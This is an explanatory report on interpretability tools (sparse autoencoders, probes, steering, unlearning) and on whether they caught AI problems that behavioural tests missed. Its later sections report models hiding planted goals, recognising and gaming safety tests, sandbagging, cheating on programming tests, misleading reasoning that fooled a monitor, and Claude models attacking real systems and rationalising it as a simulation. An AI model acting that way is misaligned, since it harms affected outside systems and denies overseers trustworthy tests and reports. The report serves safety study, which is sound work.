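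The team used activations from Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's small open models, and trained its detectors on 4,046 examples. It then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. These came from other collections of prompts and included two jailbreaks absent from training. The researchers also wrapped dangerous text in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a dangerous request during training, or repeating the request in capital letters in the out-of-distribution test.

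They measured each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

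An ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution examples, so it ranked only about one pair in a thousand the wrong way round. Detectors built from SAE latents did worse:

- A detector that used a single latent could not even fit the training examples.
- Detectors that combined about 20 latents fitted the training examples and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution examples.
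- Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations helped, but it closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that helps a probe generalize to unfamiliar prompts.

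The linear probe's success surprised the researchers too, and they concluded that developers could use such probes to monitor models cheaply. But an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee a good monitor, because if only one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, even a very accurate detector can produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

### Why the team expected the opposite

A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it has many chances to learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that separate the training examples but don't hold elsewhere. For example, the team noticed that its harmless examples included questions while its harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have learned that question marks mean "harmless" and then missed a harmful question. The team thought a detector limited to a few readable concepts, such as violence and danger, would be less likely to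 make this kind of mistake.

They suggested four explanations for why it didn't work out that way, and suspect that several of them apply:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would not have helped, though it is then surprising that the linear probe generalized so well.
2. The SAE may have learned the right concepts imprecisely, which better training might fix.
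3. Some of the necessary concepts may have been missing from the dictionary, so the detector had to approximate them with other latents. Better training might fix this too.
4. The dictionary may represent misleading patterns as clearly as meaningful ones. A detector limited to a few latents would then have no particular reason to choose the right ones.

In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the quality of SAEs, but it still counts against using them to detect harmful requests.

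### What Google DeepMind decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It kept SAEs as a tool and thought they could still help explain mysterious model failures. It said it might return to fundamental SAE research if it found an especially promising direction or someone made significant progress on the method's main faults.

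After this decision, the Google DeepMind team's next projects were all still interpretability research. It planned to study how models differ from one another, examine models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length. Google also continued its work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. People have often exaggerated the decision, and some describe it as Google DeepMind abandoning interpretability. In December 2025, the team made a separate and larger change by giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it continued its interpretability work after that too.

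Smith and colleagues said that the harmful-intent result would not have changed their plans by itself. They were also influenced by the known faults of SAEs and by other disappointing results, including three studies of probing, steering and unlearning. These studies were not fully independent of the team, since Nanda was the senior author of the probing study and Arthur Conmy, another team member, co-wrote the one on unlearning. Their involvement probably makes the negative results more credible, because both men had worked on SAEs and had reason to hope the method would succeed.

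### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes against five standard methods on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They built the SAE probes from the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes. The standard methods work directly on activations and include logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe.

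They designed the comparison to imitate a practitioner who can try every method but can't see the final test. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a separate set of validation examples and then measured its AUROC on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. An SAE probe did best on the validation examples in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding an option can lower the test score because the method that does best on the validation examples may do worse than another on new ones.

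The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favor SAEs. They cut the number of training examples, in some cases to two. They made one class much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half of the training examples, and tested probes on text unlike the training data. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

A latent's readable label can be misleading. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. Its natural label would be "living rooms", but it had learned something closer to the English words.

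In an earlier study, published in 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse when the probes could use latents from every token in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage depended heavily on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets, and using every token raised that to 19.6%. But when they added a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

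They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers had put a lot of work into these designs, but the newer ones seemed to make only slightly better probes under normal conditions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two sizes of Gemma 2 towards each of 500 concepts. Potts, who has defended interpretability against its critics, was a co-author.

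For each concept, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1), or 1.2. A 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly gets no credit for including the concept.

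The researchers also measured how well each method detected the concepts in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
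| SAE latent, chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include a concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE. Steering with the difference between average activations also beat SAEs. But SAEs steered better than linear probes did, so a direction that detects a concept well may still steer the model poorly toward it.

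Bad automatic labels seem to have caused much of the SAE's low detection score, which rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the latent. They acknowledged that the automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Even with the higher score, the SAE only matched a classifier that counts words.

Other researchers have since improved SAE steering. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model write about it. Few latents do both. One responded strongly to the word "primary", but boosting it only made the model repeat "school". Boosting a latent that promoted the word "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. They tested each latent by boosting it once on a neutral prompt and checking whether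 the expected words became more likely.

Keeping only the latents that passed this test raised the SAE's average score from 0.387 to 0.470 in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B. That beat ReFT-r1, the best method in AxBench that changes activations directly, which scored 0.401, but prompting scored 1.072. The comparison with ReFT-r1 favors SAEs, because the filter drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while ReFT-r1's score covers all 500 concepts. The SAE score in AxBench was 0.140, so most of the improvement over AxBench came from differences between the experiments other than the filter.

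Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labeled latents differently, by matching each latent's activity to the topic tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With labels from several of these sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score but still scored below prompting. This supports the view that AxBench underrated SAEs. But the method needs labeled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was supposed to be that they didn't need labels.

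SAE steering also remains fiddly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual statistical ways of choosing latents don't pick the most effective ones. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still have to find the right strength for each latent by experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in real products. Developers who can write a prompt rarely have a reason to use steering.

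### Removing dangerous knowledge

Prompting works less well for unlearning, because a determined user can often get around an instruction. Developers usually fine-tune the model instead, but then they know little about what has changed inside it. An SAE might let them find the latents for a dangerous subject and suppress only those.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four answers, which ruled out most lucky guesses. Whenever a chosen latent was active, they set its strength to a fixed negative number.

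One example used a latent for evolution and adaptation on a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. Setting the latent to zero had no effect, but setting it to about −20 made the model switch to a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence and had very little effect on its predictions of ordinary text.

Suppressing many latents at once was less precise. Farrell and colleagues compared it with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. The SAE method removed a similar amount of knowledge and did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text, but it did more damage to the model's answers about unrelated subjects, such as history and geography. The researchers concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve before they could compete.

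One such improvement came within six months. The original method suppressed a latent whenever it was active, even if the user was asking about something harmless. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) suppressed the chosen latents only if they were active on a larger share of the prompt's tokens than in about 95% of ordinary texts.

On Gemma 2 2B, this reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 100% to 29.64%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU reduced it to 50.00%, and the method Farrell and colleagues had used reduced it to 59.22%. The model kept more than 99% of its accuracy on the unrelated questions. This is one of the clearest cases of an SAE beating an established method at a task that matters for safety.

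A linear probe combined with an automatic refusal might have matched this result, because the new step works by recognizing dangerous prompts, which linear probes do very well. None of the six competing methods used a probe to block such prompts. Suppressing latents also doesn't remove any knowledge from the model's weights, so it offers no protection if someone can download the model and switch the SAE off.

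### Dictionaries with random parts

If SAEs find a model's real concepts, a trained SAE should be much better than one made partly of random numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), using three kinds of partly random SAE. In the first, the latents' directions were random and fixed throughout training. In the second, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights, which determine when each latent is active, were random and fixed.

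The partly random SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the field's standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Having latents that match their descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Trained SAEs may still learn something despite these results. Training still adjusted the rest of each partly random SAE, and even the directions with limited movement could change quite a lot. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) could point in a new direction. The researchers conclude that the standard tests can't show whether an SAE has found meaningful concepts. Much of the apparent progress on SAEs consisted of better scores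 on tests like these.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three, including the JumpReLU design that Google used for Gemma Scope, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. TopK, the design that OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%.

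Most of the tests of probing, steering and unlearning used Gemma Scope, so their results might understate how well SAEs work in general. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, so the SAE design is unlikely to explain the poor probing results.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best defense of SAEs is that these tests measured the wrong thing. SAEs can suggest concepts that nobody has labeled, and comparing them with linear probes on known concepts doesn't test that ability.

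In Google DeepMind's own study, for example, the team discovered that question marks were a misleading pattern in the training data because an SAE latent for them was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers said they might never have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had found it by reading the data. They then removed this and other misleading patterns, which probably helped the linear probe too, so SAEs may have contributed to the near-perfect score with which it outperformed them.

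Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find flaws in two datasets. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but its output often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. Many of the sentences it flagged really were ungrammatical, and a panel of three language models judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. Another latent, which responded mainly to punctuation, revealed a flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period, and the human texts in a space.

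In both cases, the researchers later found that logistic regression could reveal the same problem. They ran one of their linear probes over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But by then they already knew from the SAE what to look for. On the mislabeled grammar examples, the detector made from a single SAE latent, which has little capacity to learn labeling errors, was also considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels.

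SAEs are also convenient for this work. A linear probe combines all the differences between two sets of text into one direction, while an SAE splits them into separate latents, many of which already have labels on Neuronpedia. The SAE doesn't have to come from the model being built, so a developer could use Gemma's SAEs to check a dataset before training a much larger model on it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, also objected to the probing tests, but for a different reason. Discussing Google DeepMind's results, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs break activations down correctly. The random baselines support his argument, because if partly random latents detect concepts almost as well as trained ones, researchers can't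 learn much about a dictionary's quality from such tests.

Marks thought a fairer test would let a person decide which latents a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on their gender. They found and removed the latents related to gender, without any examples labeled by gender. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, where developers know what is wrong but can't collect the data to fix it in the usual way. He was less confident after someone showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often, since developers could probably collect the data they needed with the same effort.

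A member of Google DeepMind's team replied that the decision rested on many disappointing results, and that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they should be useful for tasks people care about. That is a reasonable standard for deciding how a team spends its time. But Marks is right that failure at detection is weak evidence of how good SAEs are at discovery.

### Was the reaction excessive?

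In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says people have told him that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't work and implied that he should study something else. He calls this an overcorrection. He argues that many latents are understandable, and that researchers can use them to trace circuits even when the reconstruction is poor, because error nodes show where the SAE has missed something. He also suggests several untried improvements, such as using earlier words in a text to help choose which latents should be active.

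He also concedes that SAEs had not helped him in his own research and that they still account for only about 80% of the variation in activations. He continues mainly because he thinks SAEs are the best available way to break a model's thinking into concepts, and that nobody can fully understand a model without doing so. That argument has become weaker since then, because researchers found in 2026 that a model's own neurons could do much of the same work, with no dictionary to train.

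Garriga-Alonso is right that "SAEs don't work" is false. But Smith and colleagues made a narrower claim, that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had somewhat overinvested in them, and later evidence mostly supports it. The improved methods for steering and unlearning came from better ways of choosing latents and deciding when to use them, and none required a better dictionary.

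SAEs have held up best as a tool for exploration. When a dataset or a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why, researchers can use an SAE to quickly find explanations to test. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging a finding by whether it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. Exploration with SAEs has met this standard at Google DeepMind, where researchers changed their dataset because of what they found with an SAE. One of them now compares SAEs to clustering, a common statistical technique for sorting data into groups, and says it's still unclear whether SAEs lead to better ideas than alternatives that need fewer resources.

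SAEs may also be worth using to remove a concept that a developer can recognize but can't easily label. Using them for unlearning that acts only on dangerous prompts is promising, but someone needs to compare this with a probe that blocks those prompts. A linear probe is the better first choice for detecting a known concept if labeled examples are available, and a prompt is the better first choice for steering a model.

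All of the promising uses can rely on existing dictionaries, such as Gemma Scope, which were expensive to make but are free to download. These uses are a good reason to keep public SAEs available for widely used models, but a much weaker reason to fund another round of SAE designs, unless researchers first show that a better dictionary would improve the results.

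## Has it caught problems that behavioural testing missed?

Interpretability has caught a few problems that behavioral tests missed, but it is not yet the main way developers find such problems. In the best example, interpretability showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on some safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. In the largest comparison of auditing tools, black-box tools found more hidden behaviors than white-box ones. After Claude models broke into real computer systems in 2026, investigators learned more from behavioral experiments than from the models' activations.

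### The hidden-objective audit

In the exercise Amodei mentioned in his essay, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret goal in early 2025 and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that such graders make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes, and it began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

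Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get around the model's tendency not to reveal the goal.

This result is weaker evidence for white-box methods than it appears, because nobody can tell how much access to the model's internals contributed. The fourth team lacked that access, but it also lacked the training data, which people can search without looking inside the model, and no team had the data alone.

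A later result removes some of this doubt. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read written descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with baseline tools, and they could succeed without access to its training data. This matters because developers have their own training data, but it rarely contains documents that describe a real flaw.

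### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a problem that nobody had planted. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before release, the measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and his colleagues, explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

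Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's average activations on tests and on ordinary requests, which gave a vector representing being tested. When the team subtracted this vector from the activations as the model ran, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

The result shows that Anthropic could not take the score of 0% at face value. The black-box alternative is to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, but this is hard. Anthropic often has one AI model build a simulated environment for another, and notes that messages from the simulated people can reveal the test because they sound AI-written.

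The figure of 8% is much less certain than the conclusion that 0% was misleading. The tests deliberately create opportunities for misbehavior, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Steering only partly reduced the model's recognition of tests, so the true rate on these tests could be higher. It could also be lower if the steering itself caused some of the bad behavior. Other steering experiments have produced similar false alarms, with models steered towards honesty confessing to faults they didn't have.

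Anthropic went on to release Sonnet 4.5. The company had learned more about the model from the steering result, but there is no public evidence that this changed its decision to release.

White-box methods found more test recognition in the next generation of models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it did not say so in its answers or written reasoning. Reading only those outputs would have missed these cases, which the team confirmed with independent methods. The finding raised doubts about the reliability of the tests, but it did not reveal a dangerous behavior, because a model that suspects a test hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

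### Comparing tools on 56 flawed models

Finding out which auditing tools work best in general takes more than one planted flaw and one surprising test score. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets by training 14 hidden behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For example, one of the resulting models flatters every user, and another subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

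The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either examples of unrevealing answers or a stronger method that also penalized confessions. They made one model for each combination of behavior, planting method and hiding method, for a total of 56.

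The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools raised this to more than half:

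- *Text completion* (58.0%) gives the target the beginning of a piece of text to continue, outside the usual chat format.
- *User sampling* (53.2%) makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- *Prefilling* (51.6%) supplies the first words of the target's answer.

These tools worked well only because another language model wrote varied inputs for them. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, they did no better than chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text completion tool, the agent never used it.

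The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table compares them with the best black-box tool on each kind of target.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Average change from adding a white-box tool to chat | Result with the best black-box tool overall |
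|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Milder training | Up 6.7 percentage points, from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Invented documents | Stronger training | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | Milder training | Less than 1 point | Modest improvement over chat |
| Demonstrations | Stronger training | Down 3.8 points | Little or no improvement over chat |

On average, the white-box tools clearly helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. Those models resemble the one in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, which also learned about its goal from invented documents. The teams' success in that exercise may therefore not extend to flaws that arise in other ways. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

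A tool can make an agent less successful by giving it false leads. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the agent spent its time investigating the target's false confessions.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provided little benefit on any type of model, but they did help in one case, where the target model was skeptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, after latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

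In another case, a model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated other people normally. Black-box sampling revealed, as none of the white-box tools did, that the model invented people who said they worked at Anthropic when it had to write messages from users. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies and found the favoritism.

Some features of the study probably made white-box tools look weaker than they are. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools examined activations from only 50 general prompts, while the best black-box tools tried many inputs and could use the agent's hints. If a model favors Russia only in policy discussions, its activations on an unrelated prompt may show little sign of it. The agent also failed to use some of the information it had. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE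 found latents about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have followed up on the clue.

The choice of targets may have had the opposite effect. Training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of its internals in ways that researchers can often read, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier study in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after narrow training and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only use prompts. This white-box advantage might not apply to a flaw with no single source.

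Black-box methods also have clear limits. In a separate 2025 exercise, people with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests of their abilities. AuditBench is therefore good evidence for trying inexpensive black-box tools first, but weaker evidence that developers can do without white-box tools.

### Probes in commercial products

Linear probes are the white-box method with the clearest use in commercial products. They need little extra computation because they read activations the model has already calculated, while a separate language model that checks the same conversation has to process all of the text again.

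Anthropic reported in January 2026 that it had combined linear probes with other classifiers to block attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The system needed one-fortieth as much computing as the company's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of requests in real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of false alarms should be lower. The probes account for only part of the reduction in computing, because the system also ran its more computationally demanding classifiers only on suspicious exchanges.

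Google DeepMind reported the same month that its research had helped it deploy probes against misuse in Gemini. Earlier probes often failed on texts much longer than those in their training data, so the researchers had to design new ones. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to look for misuse gave the best balance of cost and accuracy. Both companies' systems combine white-box and black-box methods.

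Anthropic has also tested the classifiers that stop people from using Claude for hacking. It applied them to records of three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems without the classifiers running. Based on probe scores for the models' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have stopped all three attacks.

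But the classifiers also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the models were hacking practice targets as instructed. They detect hacking but don't distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic turns them off during tests of hacking ability because they would interrupt the tests too often. They are useful for preventing misuse by customers, but this result doesn't show that a probe can detect when a model is exceeding its instructions.

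### What activations added to the 2026 investigations

The incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a practice computer and find secret information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Four models attacked real systems as a result.

Anthropic found all four incidents without looking inside a model. AI agents found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what models did. They missed the fourth, which staff found later while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

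Interpretability was part of the effort to explain this behaviour. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted that explanation in its first report, in July. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, and said the company should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

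Behavioral experiments provided most of the evidence for the new conclusion. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. Researchers then edited the record to make the internet look more real and let the model continue. Just before it committed to uploading the package, the edited version acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of cases, up from about 11%, but the model was no less likely to go ahead. It dropped the original plan only when researchers added a message plainly stating that the system was on the public internet.

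The researchers also interrupted the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this up to 88% of the time shortly after settling on its plan, but the rate later fell almost to zero. When the question included a promise that operators would not see the answer, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases, compared with 13% without that promise.

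Anthropic then looked for signs of doubt in the activations with two tools. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. If an activation is close to the average for "perhaps", for example, the model may be representing uncertainty even if it doesn't write the word.

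Both tools found some evidence of unspoken doubt:

- Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text used as a control.
- NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which the model had explicitly called it simulated.
- In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model said its actions were harmless, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was making excuses to continue.

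Anthropic acknowledges that the last result has an innocent explanation. The model was arguing that it could continue, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" might just summarize the text. The 19% is harder to explain that way, because the surrounding text didn't suggest that anything was real. But the model was looking at real websites, and its activations could reflect that even if it hadn't concluded that they were real.

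A second case had a better control. An unreleased research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued with its task anyway. NLA descriptions showed signs of excuse-making in 10 of the 210, and researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That contrast is encouraging but may rest on very few answers. If the comparison group was only the 15 remaining answers to this question, the same rate of about 5% would produce fewer than one positive result, so finding none would be weak evidence of a difference.

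For Claude Opus 4.7, behavioral experiments identified the cause without evidence from the model's internals. The model knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice saying that access was forbidden cut its use of the company's system from about 69% of cases to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

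Anthropic, which has one of the strongest interpretability teams, calls the internal evidence about Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and only "weakly suggestive". It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The activations supported a conclusion that the behavioral experiments had already made likely, so they added confidence but probably didn't change the outcome of the investigation.

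The search for a remedy also relied on behavioral tests. Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but it compared versions of Mythos 5 that had received different training. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained on more tasks that rewarded appropriate restraint averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such tasks out of the released model's training, and the finding could change how it trains future models.

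### When models don't write down their reasoning

The incidents also revealed a weakness in black-box monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted that model's claims about a simulation. When researchers hid the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. So another black-box method would have caught the problem in this case. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

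Lindsey supports his concern about unwritten reasoning with two findings. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Claude result measures ability, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. The OpenAI result bears more directly on whether someone who reads a model's reasoning can tell what it is doing. Neither shows how often models leave out something dangerous. Still, if both trends continue, developers will have less reason to trust a monitor that depends on written reasoning.

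Silent reasoning makes white-box monitors harder to check, even as the need for them grows. Anthropic had more confidence in its readings of Mythos 5 because they matched the model's answers and behavior. If a model writes less, investigators will have less text to compare with its activations and will have to rely more on changing the activations and observing what the model does.

An outside review from October 2026 suggests that developers still lack strong evidence about their models' intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, partly because the models were unlikely to be very capable of causing harm undetected. The report also argued that Anthropic would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior, given its experience with earlier models,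 its knowledge of how it had trained these ones, and its alignment tests. The company acknowledged that its models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but didn't remove anything.

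METR would not have had to rely so heavily on the models' limited capabilities if interpretability could already show reliably whether a model had dangerous aims. Anthropic's audits had used white-box methods since at least Sonnet 4.5, so this reliance suggests that those methods still added only modestly to the overall safety case.

The review also strengthens the argument for further work, because limited capabilities provide only temporary safety. METR's judgment applied to models from July, before Mythos 5.2, which is better at reasoning silently. That ability could help a model cause harm undetected, which weakens METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low. Developers will therefore need better evidence of what their models intend, but in the Mythos 5 investigation, investigators could not determine intent from the activations even for a single transcript.

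## Would the useful results have come without the spending?

Developers would probably have linear probes and steering vectors today even if nobody had funded mechanistic interpretability after 2020, because the basic ideas behind both are older. Interpretability researchers adapted those ideas to language models, gathered evidence about why the tools work, and found some of their safety uses. How much the spending contributed depends on how long other people would have taken to do the same.

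### Linear probes

Linear probes are a decade old. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of an image model. In the image classifier ResNet-50, a probe on an early layer misclassified 94% of pictures, while one near the end misclassified 31%.

Alain and Bengio could partly explain the difference. A network can't gain information about a picture while processing it, but it can rearrange the information until a simple classifier can use it. Training pushes the last layer to do this because the network's own final step is a linear classifier, and earlier layers do it to a lesser extent as a by-product. They also found that probes can do well on a network that has learned nothing, so one of the main warnings about interpreting probes has been known since the method was introduced.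 On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

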